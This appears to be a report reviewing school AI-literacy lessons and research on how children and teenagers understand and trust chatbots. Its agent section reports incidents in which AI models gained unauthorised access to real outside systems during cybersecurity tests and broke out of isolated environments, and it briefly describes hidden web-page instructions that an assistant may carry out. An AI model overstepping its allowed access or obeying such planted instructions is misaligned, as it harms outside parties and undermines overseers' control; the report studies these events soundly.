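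Morales wants pupils to recognise that AI systems "are only as reliable as the data used to train them". This is an adequate explanation for a program that sorts pictures but an incomplete one for a chatbot, which can get facts wrong even when its training text contains no errors, as Kalai and colleagues showed. A pupil who has learned only about bad data might reasonably assume that it is safe to copy from a chatbot trained on an accurate encyclopaedia.

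A lesson from Stanford CRAFT, a collection of free AI lessons for high schools, goes beyond data to design choices and society. In one hour, pupils type everyday words into an image search, record what the results suggest about race and gender, and discuss how ordinary people can question, audit and respond to such systems. Looking at many results together matters because bias is often invisible in a single one. Forty pictures of male doctors in a row would be worth asking about, for example, though one would prove nothing.

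### Chatbots that feel like friends

Common Sense Education, the schools arm of Common Sense Media, pays the most attention to chatbots as companions. Its collection *AI Literacy Lessons for Grades 6–12* has 25 entries, some of which are versions of the same lesson. Five concern chatbots that seem human or friendly, and two are mainly about finding or checking reliable information.

The questions in the older lessons are fairly gentle. In Common Sense Education's *AI Chatbots & Friendship*, pupils list the qualities of a good friend, consider how a chatbot might help someone and reflect on what is special about human friendship. A newer lesson from the same publisher, *Designed to Feel Human*, teaches pupils the names of techniques chatbots use: sycophancy (consistently agreeing with users or telling them what they want to hear), simulated curiosity (asking follow-up questions to seem interested)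 and authority signalling (sounding certain to make an answer seem more credible). Pupils also learn that a chatbot may draw on past conversations to act as if it had a history with them.

These terms are useful because they connect friendliness with error. A pupil who shows a chatbot a weak essay and gets praise has received a bad judgement that checking names and dates would not reveal. Common Sense overstates one point when it tells pupils that these features "aren't accidents", because some of them can be. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. Companies are responsible for such behaviour whether or not they intended it, but pupils who think every flaw is deliberate will misunderstand how training can go wrong.

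Common Sense Education's *Drifting Toward the Chatbot* (2026) covers "relational drift", in which someone who starts by asking a chatbot homework questions gradually tells it more personal things over weeks of use. Pupils judge realistic scenarios and identify uses for which AI "is not a safe source of support".

Common Sense Education's *What Is AI?* (2025), an introductory lesson still in the same collection, was last updated in 2023. At the end, pupils line up along a wall according to whether they think generative AI will be mostly helpful or harmful to society, and may move as they hear classmates' reasons. The teacher then reminds them that "we're each in control of how we use it". This fits badly with the idea that chatbots can pull people into habits they never chose, which would leave users only partly in control.

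### The materials compared

| Material | Framing | Failures taught | Example used | Risks named | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi Foundation's LLM lesson | Pattern-matcher and tool; "not a human" | Inaccuracy, bias | Chatbot compared with a search engine | Trusting unreliable output | Decide whether an LLM suits the task |
| CodeAI's *Computing Foundations for a Digital Age* | Pattern-matcher, assistant, "co-creator" | Hallucination, bias | AI predictions about the future | Misinformation, loss of privacy | Analyse and refine the output |
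| Common Sense Education's collection | Tool that companies design to feel human | Bias, sycophancy, false certainty | Scenarios of relational drift | Attachment, deepfakes, facial recognition | Check sources; limit some uses |
| Stanford CRAFT's audit lesson | Product of data, design and society | Bias | Image searches for everyday words | Stereotypes of race and gender | Question, audit and respond |
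| AI for Education's detective lesson | Tool to test | Hallucination | A real case and pupils' own tests | Overreliance | Fact-check; propose remedies |
| Charleston's student course, described by Gecker and Bynum | Tool | Invented studies | Help with a research paper | Loss of privacy | Verify; withhold personal information |
| The Indian Community School's programme, described by Morales | Pattern-matcher | Bias, hallucination | Sorting ambiguous buttons | Use of water, energy and land; loss of privacy | Ask for access, or walk away; ask who decides |

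One pupil can do most of the actions in the last column with a single answer. CodeAI's project is a partial exception. Pupils collect historical data, have an AI system predict the future of fashion, healthcare or climate policy, and criticise the predictions. Because they can't look up whether the predictions are correct, they have to examine the assumptions behind them, a skill that most lessons on hallucination leave out.

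The Indian Community School goes furthest in teaching about public decisions. In middle school, pupils study the data centres spreading across Wisconsin, including who profits, who suffers the environmental harm, and whether Native Nations have had a meaningful say. From sixth grade, they may also ask a teacher for access to an AI tool, and the teacher decides according to the purpose. None of the seven sets lists reporting a fault to the company responsible as an aim, unless CRAFT's "respond" includes it. That seems a pity, because even young pupils can report a fault.

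### Misuse, agents and loss of control

The lesson materials address deliberate misuse mainly through deepfakes. Common Sense has one lesson on altered images and consent and another on deepfake nudes. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's AI safety lessons, which Teachwire reviewed favourably, cover deepfakes along with data privacy, misinformation and fact-checking. "AI safety" here means keeping pupils safe when they use AI or come across its output, whereas AI researchers often use the term to mean preventing powerful systems from doing serious harm or escaping human control.

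The term "sycophancy" appears only in Common Sense's lesson on human-like design. The roughly seventy lesson titles in the first semester of CodeAI's Indiana course mention neither sycophancy nor companion chatbots. The course has a unit on cybersecurity, with lessons on privacy, security risks and protecting data, but the titles suggest that it covers the security of networks and information in general. *AI Security Literacy* (2026) describes the same gap across the field, with work on AI literacy treating security as peripheral and research on attacks against AI models aimed at experts. In one such attack, which matters a good deal for agents, someone hides an instruction in a web page, and an AI assistant that reads the page for a user may carry it out.

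Neither agents that take actions nor loss of human control appears in the titles of Common Sense's 25 entries or CodeAI's Indiana lessons, in the outline of the Raspberry Pi Foundation's language-model lesson, or in the full text of *Interacting with Language Models*. Teachers could raise both under broader headings, such as CodeAI's "AI's Role in Society" or "Just Because We Can, Should We?". In *Interacting with Language Models*, the word "agents" in the question "How can you continue to improve AI agents once they've been created?" refers to chatbots and voice assistants.

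The same lesson comes close to the subject in its opening game. Pupils meet a system that follows hidden instructions from someone else, and they work out its purpose from its behaviour. CodeAI uses the game to teach the value of a model card and to get pupils used to the interface. With ten more minutes, a teacher could ask what would change if the food chatbot could also place orders, whose instructions it should follow if the pupil and the shop disagreed, and who should be able to stop it. This discussion would require no new software, and the teacher wouldn't need to claim that the chatbot wants anything.

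The gap likely has a practical cause. A teacher can safely show a hallucination in a few minutes with a free chatbot, but an agent can't do anything interesting without access to accounts or files, which schools are reluctant to grant.

### Company money in AI lessons

AI companies pay for, help write or provide much of this teaching. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer schools training in how to use their tools, according to Gecker and Bynum. In 2024 Common Sense Media and OpenAI launched a free course on ChatGPT for teachers, and in 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union, announced a $23 million training academy backed by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. CodeAI calls OpenAI "a major investment partner" on the page for *AI Foundations*, the full version of its high-school course.

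CodeAI argues that its partnership with OpenAI benefits pupils because OpenAI knows how these systems work, and that this expertise "shapes what those students actually learn", starting with a technical review of how the course covers AI systems, safety and responsible use. Another argument for the partnership is that CodeAI's course, which fills 180 class periods, is free for schools. Extensive AI training is expensive, and Gecker and Bynum report concern that pupils in poorly funded districts may get less of it.

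The argument against company sponsorship is that it creates a conflict of interest. A company that sells chatbots gains when pupils become confident, regular users, and it has less to gain from a lesson on refusing to use chatbots or on whether a town should accept a data centre. Free training in one company's tools can also work as advertising. CodeAI's arrangement includes "partner recognition" in its messages to teachers and district leaders throughout the year, the kind of publicity sponsors pay for. The influence can also reach beyond one publisher. The OECD's website for the AILit Framework credits CodeAI's support and features AI for Oceans, a CodeAI activity, as a model lesson.

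Lessons developed with company involvement still cover the best-known failures. Google DeepMind helped develop a lesson on why language models aren't always trustworthy, and pupils in CodeAI's course look for hallucinations and bias. If company involvement has an effect, it is more likely to be on which topics get less time. In CodeAI's second semester, pupils build web apps with AI as a "creative partner", although the semester also aims to develop their judgement about when AI shouldn't help. The Indian Community School, which designed its own programme, spends time on energy and water. Funding may not explain this difference, because Morales attributes the school's choice to its community's values.

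Schools can also fund AI literacy training from other sources. In Utah, a $500,000 grant from a local healthcare provider funded an eight-person team that travelled the state and gave more than 150 AI literacy trainings. Teachers first learn how AI works, including bias, hallucination and privacy, and can then choose further training on specific tools. A publisher that does rely on an AI company could address much of the suspicion by publishing the changes the company's reviewers requested.

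## The arguments for calling AI a tool, a pattern-matcher or an agent

Lessons can accurately describe the same chatbot as a tool, a pattern-matcher or an agent. Which description is most useful depends on what someone needs to predict. The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained why in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which distinguished three ways a person playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. He called them stances.

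### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The physical stance uses the laws of nature and the physical state of the machine. In principle it could predict a chess computer's every move, but the calculation would be far too long, so people mostly use it to explain breakdowns, such as a computer that won't reply because it is unplugged. The design stance uses knowledge of what the parts are for. Someone who knew the program could follow its instructions and arrive at the same move, as long as nothing had broken. The intentional stance treats the computer as having goals, such as checkmate, and information, such as where the pieces stand. The player then works out the most sensible move given those goals and that information.

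Intentional predictions, which treat the machine as trying to win, are the least secure. They fail when the machine breaks down or when the program has a weakness that an ideal player would not have. Dennett defended them because the best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the code. A player could always refuse to treat the machine this way, he wrote, "and accept its checkmates". The method did not depend on whether the computer really had beliefs and desires, because a player who spoke instead of its "information-store and goal-specifications" would predict the same moves.

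People can also switch stances without contradicting themselves. Someone playing against the computer takes the intentional stance, a programmer redesigning it takes the design stance, and a person repairing it takes the physical stance.

The framings in AI lessons don't match these stances one to one. Chen and colleagues used the physical stance as the basis for their video about how LLMs generate text, but next-token prediction fits the design stance better, since it describes what the software does regardless of the chips it runs on. The tool framing also uses the design stance, but applies it to the purpose of the whole product. It adds the claim that the user is in charge, which isn't part of any of the stances. Only the agent framing uses the intentional stance, and, as with chess, it helps most when nobody can follow the system's workings step by step.

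### "It only predicts the next word"

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make an unusually strong case for the pattern-matcher framing. They describe text generation as a random walk through a huge network of tokens, where training has set the probability of each step given the text so far. Nothing in the walk distinguishes a true continuation from a false one, so on this account hallucination is to be expected. Larger models write more fluently, but the process stays the same. Quattrociocchi and colleagues worry most that a finished answer makes it easy to skip the work of judging.

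Calling AI a pattern-matcher gives pupils a reason to distrust its fluent prose on any subject, including those no lesson has covered. It also explains how AI picks up bias from its training text.

It is less certain that calling AI a tool will discourage attachment. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that knowing a chatbot is a computer program may not stop people from responding to it as if it had a mind. They compare this to the way people keep seeing a face in a cloud even though they know it is a cloud.

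Critics also question how Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare AI with people. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) objects that the comparison includes all the support people get from their bodies, societies and institutions but reduces AI to the part that generates text. A fairer comparison would include the search tools, automatic checks and human reviewers that often surround a model.

A second objection is to the claim that LLMs work from regularities in text and have no representations of the world. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a GPT-like model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed. A system can therefore learn something about what produces a sequence by learning to predict it, at least in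 a setting as small as a board game. Freire and colleagues add that finding such information inside a model doesn't show that the model understands it as a person would.

Bias also has sources other than training text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that refuses political questions or answers them with the official line. Its developers built some of this behaviour into the model during post-training, and filters in the official app add more. A pupil taught that bias comes from unrepresentative data would miss both causes.

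Lin accepts that current LLMs predict the next token, but says it is a mistake to treat this as a complete account of the finished product. Lin cites a case in which researchers gave a model access to genetics databases. The model still predicted tokens, but the resulting system scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while models without such access scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

Mathematics shows even more clearly why it can be misleading to say that a chatbot "only predicts the next word". Lin describes systems in which a language model proposes many candidate solutions, a separate program scores them, and the search builds on the best ones. One such system, AlphaEvolve, was tested on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. AI systems have since proved results that had been open for decades. A pupil who hears that description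 of a chatbot could reasonably conclude that AI can't solve a problem nobody has solved before, which is now false. Knowing that a chatbot predicts the next word doesn't tell a pupil how capable it is, just as knowing that a chess program picks the next move doesn't tell them how well it plays.

The same kind of model can make up the title of a novel Isabel Allende never wrote and contribute to a correct proof. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but nothing checked the title. Pupils would do better to learn that a language model generates text by predicting tokens, rather than that it "only" predicts tokens, and then to ask what, if anything, has checked the result.

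### Keeping people responsible

The best arguments for calling AI a tool are about the people who build and use it. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object to sentences such as "ChatGPT helps the students" because they leave out who built the system and who decided to use it. They suggest saying who is using a system and what for, and asking what it is "good for" instead of "good at". Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), writing for the US privacy organisation EPIC in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, insist that generative AI systems are products and argue that describing them as people lets large technology companies control the debate about regulation. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) makes a similar argument about the language of public policy.

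Lin recounts a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave out wrong information. A tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. An advantage of the tool framing is that pupils who see AI as a product will find this ruling obvious.

But the ruling doesn't depend on the chatbot being a tool. Employers are often held responsible for what their staff do at work, and owners for what their dogs do, though neither staff nor dogs are tools. Schools can teach that people remain responsible for an AI system without teaching that its user controls everything it does.

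The idea of a tool also brings expectations from older machines. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that people learned from these machines to expect a device either to work or not. Generative AI, however, may do one task well and fail at another that looks almost the same. They add that people who notice this often start thinking of the system as a colleague, which misleads them in other ways.

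The claim that users are in control is hardest to defend for AI agents. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The attempts lasted about 10 to 34 hours. OpenAI also disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

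The tool framing leads to some of the right questions about these incidents, such as who left the connection open and why the instructions did not specify which systems the models could attack. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, and people were responsible for isolating them.

However, the wording that Bender and Inie recommend doesn't fit what happened. "Anthropic's staff used a model to break into a company" would be false, because the staff had set an exercise and found out about the break-ins afterwards. An accurate sentence has to make the model its subject, and can then add who built the test and who failed to isolate it. A pupil who learned that AI does what its user tells it to would not expect this to happen.

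### What the agent description predicts

Someone who thinks of an AI system as pursuing a goal will expect it to look for ways around obstacles, including ones nobody thought to forbid. This is roughly what happened in Anthropic's tests, where models were searching for a piece of secret information and some kept searching in places unrelated to the exercise.

To find out what had driven this behaviour, Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from points partway through the records and changed the evidence they saw. In the most serious case, the model had repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. Clearer evidence that they were real had no meaningful effect on its behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. An observer would have predicted its behaviour better by asking what would complete the task than by relying on its statements. A different model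 became much less likely to go ahead with the attack when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised it. The agent framing is useful in practice because it suggests that people can change a system's behaviour by changing its goal, its information or its limits.

Anthropic's own reports also illustrate a weakness in this framing. In July the company wrote that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs. Dennett's method allows people to infer what a system believes without taking its word for it, as a chess player works out what the computer "knows" from the position and how it plays. Pupils could apply the same caution when a chatbot explains why it made a mistake.

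Knowing a system's goal also isn't enough to predict how often it will misbehave. When Anthropic recreated the most serious incident in a simulation, the model involved was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models. All three models had the same goal, so something else must explain the difference, and Anthropic suspects changes in training. A commenter on *Grokking the intentional stance*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, generally accepts Dennett's account of what people mean by an agent, but says arguments about AI risk can't rest on it and instead need evidence about how particular systems work and how they are developing.

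The models in these incidents did harm by pursuing a task that people had given them, so the incidents don't support the kind of agent shown in films, either. Anthropic found no goals beyond that task and no attempt to hide what the models had done, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

The agent framing adds less for a chatbot that can only produce text. Freire and colleagues caution that producing language is not the same as acting independently in the world. They call a system an "agentic tool" if it pursues goals with some autonomy but people set its goals and limits. The term would suit a lesson on AI agents, provided the teacher made clear that people can set limits badly.

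### Should teachers stop saying "thinks"?

The argument against using human words for AI goes back to at least 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott, quoted by Bender and Inie, complained about researchers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. According to Educators Technology, a website for teachers, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan likewise warned that careless use of "believes" and "thinks" hides how the system works. Bender and Inie would go much further and avoid saying that a system makes "mistakes" or that someone "asked" it a question, because both words imply that the system has a mind.

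The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *The effects of anthropomorphisation on students' mental models of AI* (2025) bases advice for teachers on such arguments. It advises them to replace "listens" with "records" and "creates" with "generates", and to avoid wording that gives an AI system too much agency. Instead of "the AI system learns", it recommends a sentence about the developers who trained the system. The guidance says that describing things in human terms can help younger children understand science. It describes little danger in doing this with the tides, more with monkeys, which are closer to people, and more still with AI.

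In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) raises the concern that people may start to see themselves as language models. A pupil who has learned that a machine writes convincing essays by completing patterns might decide that human thought is nothing more than that, and that fluent writing is all there is to understanding. Capraro presents this as a hypothesis, with no direct evidence yet of how common it is. Capraro doesn't propose banning the word "thinks" from descriptions of AI, but if the hypothesis is right, such a ban would address only part of the problem. Teachers would also have to explain what people do that language models don't.

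Careful vocabulary doesn't guarantee accuracy, either. In its model description of an LLM, the Raspberry Pi Foundation doesn't claim that the system thinks or understands, but it does claim that the system compares a prompt with the "vast dataset of text" used to train it. An LLM normally can't do this, because it has no access to that text after training. A pupil taught this description might picture a search engine and then struggle to explain how the system could come up with a book that appears nowhere in the data.

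Several writers think a ban is the wrong aim. Educators Technology says a ban is neither possible nor useful, and advises teachers to use precise language themselves and make sure pupils know the mechanism. Saßmannshausen and Wagener keep the familiar words but put the logical symbol for "not" before them, so "¬thinking" means thinking unlike a human's. This notation might work on a classroom poster, but it is hard to say aloud.

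*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) is a more direct challenge, because it recommends reasoning about the psychology of AI in human terms. It argues that pretraining teaches an LLM to simulate many kinds of character, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. Users are therefore dealing with something like a character in a story that the model is writing. This combines the pattern-matcher and agent framings, because the patterns in the text include patterns in how people behave. If the account is right, asking what such a character would do next is a sensible way to predict what the system will do. It appeared on Anthropic's research blog, and Bender and Inie would point out that companies selling AI benefit when people find it human. That is a reason to test the account's predictions carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong.

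Teachers could judge each word by what it leads pupils to expect. "The agent is trying to complete the booking" usefully suggests that it may try another website if the first one fails. "The chatbot is sorry" suggests that it will take more care next time, but an apology in its output is not evidence of that. "Thinks" correctly suggests that a system may go through intermediate steps, but wrongly suggests that those steps resemble a person's.

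### Goals and feelings are separate claims

Saying that an AI pursues a goal does not imply that it has feelings. Freire and colleagues draw on research showing that people judge minds along two dimensions: agency, which includes planning and self-control, and experience, which includes pain and pleasure. A chess computer scores at least a little on agency and nothing on experience. Dennett called talk of a system's beliefs and desires "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it borrows only the ideas of rationality, perception and action, and he treated this way of describing a system as independent of whether the system was conscious.

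Researchers can test whether a system pursues a goal by blocking one route and seeing whether it finds another, but they have no generally accepted equivalent for feelings because they don't agree on a theory of consciousness. In a 2020 survey that Freire and colleagues cite, about 3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In another survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024, and 25% that it would exist by 2034.

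Many school materials reject the idea that AI is an agent along with the idea that it thinks or feels. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's guidance warns that pupils who believe AI can think may also ascribe emotions to it, which leads them to see it as having intentions and a moral character. Some children may well reason this way, but the guidance responds by discouraging every step, including the talk of agency that would help a pupil predict what an AI agent might do. Similarly, the AILit Framework teaches pupils about patterns and simulated emotions but mentions AI agents only in its glossary.

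Even the denial of feelings needs careful wording. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not claim that the model experiences emotions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Identifies ‘Emotional Vectors’ Inside Claude That Can Influence AI Behavior*. A teacher can still tell pupils that a chatbot's "I'm so happy for you" is not evidence that it feels happy, but it would be wrong to add that nothing inside the model corresponds to the word "happy".

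A class could practise the distinction on an imaginary agent that orders library books. Pupils would sort sentences such as "It is trying to find a cheaper copy", "It has no record that the shop is closed" and "It feels bad about the late delivery", and say what they would have to observe to tell whether each was true. For the first, they could remove the cheapest copy from sale and see what the agent did next, but they would find it much harder to design a test for the third.

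## What children and teenagers believe about AI before and during use

A child may say that a chatbot is "programmed by humans" and then ask whether it is happy. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, call this dual consciousness. They reviewed 35 studies in which under-18s used chatbots built on LLMs, and found it in eight. In their view, these children know that the chatbot is a machine and are playing along, as they might with a puppet.

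If that is right, telling pupils that AI is not human will often repeat what they already know and may not change what they do. In twelve of the studies, children explained chatbots' behaviour in human terms, especially when something went wrong. They described a chatbot that went silent as hungry, tired, scared or even dead. Some older children told chatbots about family conflicts or suicidal thoughts because they felt safe from judgement.

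### Why children see a person in a chatbot

Jayathilake and Ma group the causes of anthropomorphism using the three-factor theory of the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues. The first factor is knowledge of humans. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so this knowledge comes to mind first when they meet something unfamiliar. The second is the wish to predict. Attributing wants and moods to a thing makes its behaviour seem less uncertain. The third is the wish for company, which is stronger in people who lack human contact.

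The review found four chatbot features that encouraged children to see chatbots as human. It matched three to the theory and added the fourth.

| Feature | Studies | Examples | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like persona | 19 | A backstory, a voice, saying "I" | Knowledge of humans |
| Supportive companionship | 16 | "Your AI friend", encouragement, jokes | Wish for company |
| Adaptive scaffolding | 14 | Harder questions as a child improves, help when a child hesitates | Wish to predict |
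| Non-human character | 10 | A penguin, an emu, a talking tree | Extends the theory |

The third match is the least convincing. If people explain things in human terms when they can't predict them, they should have less need to do so with a tutor that gives predictable help. The breakdowns fit the theory better, because "it's tired" is a guess about why the chatbot stopped, and it suggests waiting a while.

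Jayathilake and Ma conclude that coherent conversation is enough to make a chatbot seem human, so giving it a robot's face or a cartoon body may do little to prevent this. That is plausible, but many of the talking animals in the studies they reviewed also had voices and moved in time with their speech. Jayathilake and Ma recorded which features the original researchers thought made the characters seem human. Showing that conversation alone is enough would require removing the other features and seeing how children respond.

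The theory also suggests that only correcting pupils' vocabulary will have a limited effect. Replacing "the AI thinks" with "the program calculates" may make pupils slower to draw on what they know about people. But they will still want to predict what the chatbot will do next, and will probably return to human explanations unless the lesson gives them a better way to predict it. Suppose a chatbot loses track of something from the start of a long conversation. A pupil might say "It wasn't listening", which is a poor explanation, but telling them "AI doesn't listen" doesn't explain what happened either. A pupil who learns that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once can predict the problem and paste the information in again.

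Vocabulary does even less to address the wish for company. A pupil who talks to a chatbot every evening because nobody else is around could still be lonely while describing the chatbot in mechanical terms.

### What children do when the answer may be wrong

Some eighth-graders researching prophets for a lesson on the novel *Persepolis* wrote down an AI-generated claim from their search results that "the Christian prophet Moses got chocolate stains out of T-shirts". *AI just keeps guessing* (Dangol, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) retells this story from the *New York Times* and summarises research on why children believe such answers. Middle-school pupils accepted a wrong multiplication because ChatGPT had set out the steps neatly, and a list of invented scientific papers because the titles and dates looked plausible. But children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars readily noticed mistakes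 about those subjects.

Older pupils have the same difficulty with subjects they don't know. In *Generative AI as a lab partner* (2024), 19 high-school students in seven groups used ChatGPT during a physics lab and mostly took its answers as true. One group knew so little about waves and sound that it could barely challenge the answers. Another said ChatGPT could be trusted because it knew about previous research. *Investigating Conversational Agents to Support Secondary School Students Learning CSP* (2026) reports comments from secondary pupils who used ChatGPT in computing. Only one raised any doubt about its credibility, after noticing a hallucination, though others may have had doubts they didn't write down.

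Abdelghani and colleagues (2025) asked 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 to investigate science problems with ChatGPT. The pupils often relied on it too much, and many struggled to ask clear questions or judge the answers. Those who said they understood ChatGPT better tended to do worse at both. A French school workshop later built on the study's tasks.

Some children test a chatbot before they believe it. For *Ask Me Anything* (Vahedian Movahed and Martin, 2025), 63 US pupils from first grade and grades 6 to 8 questioned a chatbot about astronomy, dinosaurs or shoes in spring 2023. The chatbot ran on text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI language model. The pupils generally trusted it, but a few began with questions they could already answer, such as how big a *T. rex* was, and gained confidence in the chatbot when it answered correctly.

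Asking about familiar facts is a better test of a person who claims to know about dinosaurs than of a language model, because the facts a 12-year-old knows about *T. rex* appear all over the model's training text. Kalai and colleagues' explanation of hallucination predicts more errors on facts that appear only once in that text. A chatbot that answers a pupil's questions about famous dinosaurs correctly may therefore still be wrong about an obscure one.

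Dangol and colleagues tried to let children find AI errors without subject knowledge. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), originally a test for AI systems. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the player must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In two design sessions, 21 children aged 6 to 11 solved puzzles themselves, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to solve them, and compared its grids with its written explanations. The children could also give GPT-4o hints.

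Even children who couldn't yet read fluently quickly saw that some of the AI's grids were wrong. They were surprised and amused when it failed puzzles they found easy, and this started conversations about how AI solves problems differently from people. The activity is a good way to show that AI can explain a wrong answer confidently. But the researchers had chosen ARC partly because AI was bad at it, and the children could compare each answer with one they had worked out. A pupil reading an AI's answer about prophets has no answer of their own to check it against. Newer models are also much better at ARC puzzles, so a class that repeated the activity with one might see few mistakes.

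In *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) directly observed whether children checked an AI's suggestion. They recruited 12 children in China, aged 8 to 10, to play a biology game with an AI helper built on the model Qwen-Plus. Each child read a knowledge card and made a first judgement. The helper then gave a partly wrong suggestion, which the child could accept, look for evidence about or question. In the 11 usable sessions, one child accepted the suggestion, three looked for evidence, five questioned it and two made no choice.

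This result is less encouraging than it sounds, because the game stopped the children at the right moment and offered them three options, two of which were ways of doubting the AI. A chatbot used for homework normally offers no such prompt. The children also made only nine choices between them. Even if they had been a random sample, one acceptance in nine would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to almost half.

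The questions also varied in quality. Of the five children who challenged the helper, three identified what was wrong with the idea, one cited evidence from the game, and one disagreed without giving a reason. A teacher who wanted pupils to be critical would presumably prefer the first four responses.

The helper spoke to some children as a partner ("Let's take a look together"), to others as a plain tool, and to a third group in a mix of both styles. All four children with the partner questioned it, while those with the tool more often looked for evidence. The groups were far too small to show that friendliness makes children readier to argue, and critics of the companion framing would expect the opposite. The design also assigned four children to each group, but the results list five for the tool and two for the mix.

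### A trustworthy chatbot that gives wrong answers

Children don't always think a trustworthy chatbot has to tell the truth. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 US learners aged about 7 to 18 build chatbots on top of existing language models. The learners wrote each chatbot's purpose and rules, and used sliders to set traits such as how confident it sounded and how openly it explained its limits.

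Middle-school pupils built 34 hobby chatbots, of which five were meant to give wrong answers and five to talk nonsense. One pupil called a deliberately wrong chatbot and an accurate one both "pretty trustworthy", because each did what it was meant to do. Ozturk and colleagues take this as evidence that some children base trust on whether a system fulfils its purpose. This is a reasonable use of the word, since adults also call a trick coin reliable. But someone who uses the chatbot without knowing its purpose could be misled.

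After lessons on hallucination, many pupils still made their chatbots sound very confident. Ozturk and colleagues suggest that children may confuse sounding certain with being reliable, or may see confidence as a matter of style. At least one pupil clearly understood the difference. This pupil set confidence high for a joke chatbot that was supposed to be wrong, so that it would insist it was right, and medium for an academic one, so that a user could correct it.

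Another pupil added a rule telling the chatbot to double-check information, and was satisfied that it worked because the chatbot's displayed reasoning included the words "double check the information". Those words don't show that the chatbot checked anything. The errors did decrease, but the software may have been responsible. The researchers had set up the software to secretly rewrite some answers to make them wrong, so that pupils would encounter hallucinations. It did this when another model rated a pupil's instructions as unclear or too vague, and stopped when the instructions improved.

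Pupils could therefore conclude from experience that clear instructions stop chatbots from hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues' birthday test showed that such instructions are much less reliable outside the workshop. Ozturk and colleagues' activity would be less likely to mislead pupils if teachers revealed at the end that the chatbot had been altered and let pupils try the same rules on an unaltered one.

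### Teenagers' trust depends on the task

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, surveyed 152 pupils in Shanghai (average age 16) who had used chatbots such as DeepSeek and ChatGPT. They found no significant link between AI literacy and trust (a correlation of 0.10). One possible reason is that pupils rated their own literacy. In interviews with 15 of them, most claimed to understand AI fairly well, but when pressed could say only things like "it can chat". Another is that the questionnaire measured trust in general, which can stay the same even as pupils get better at judging when to trust a chatbot.

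The teenagers' average trust score was about 36 on a scale from 12 to 60, which is the midpoint, though Qiu and colleagues describe their trust as relatively high. The interviews fit that description better, perhaps because the researchers had picked experienced users. One interviewee said that if they were unsure of an answer and ChatGPT or a similar chatbot gave a different one, "I'll definitely believe it". Fourteen of the fifteen interviewees had received bad answers, including invented facts, yet most kept using chatbots. Many blamed their own prompts and rephrased the question.

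These teenagers mostly saw AI as a tool for schoolwork. One objected when the interviewer asked whether a chatbot "tries its best", because the phrase made it sound too human. The same teenager had seen chatbots invent references for essays, but would still respond to a wrong answer by opening a new chat and rewording the question. Pupils like this would gain less from further lessons against anthropomorphism than from learning when rewording can help and when they need another source.

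Teenagers were more cautious in a health study. In *From Efficiency to Meaning*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 23 US teenagers aged 14 to 17 to imagine that their mother had just been diagnosed with coeliac disease, which makes eating gluten harmful. The teenagers questioned ChatGPT about the disease and then designed AI tools for the family. Most trusted AI for first information but wanted a doctor to confirm a diagnosis. They disagreed about whether AI should offer emotional support. Some welcomed its reassuring tone, while others found it unsettling when a machine acted human.

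The teenagers' caution depended mainly on what was at stake, which is sensible but different from knowing where a chatbot is reliable. One teenager thought ChatGPT would have been especially helpful with a grandfather's rare disease, although models tend to be less accurate on topics that are rare in their training data. Another believed that ChatGPT gathers information from the internet and "doesn't generate its own information obviously". This is partly true when a chatbot searches the web, but even then the model writes the answer and can get it wrong.

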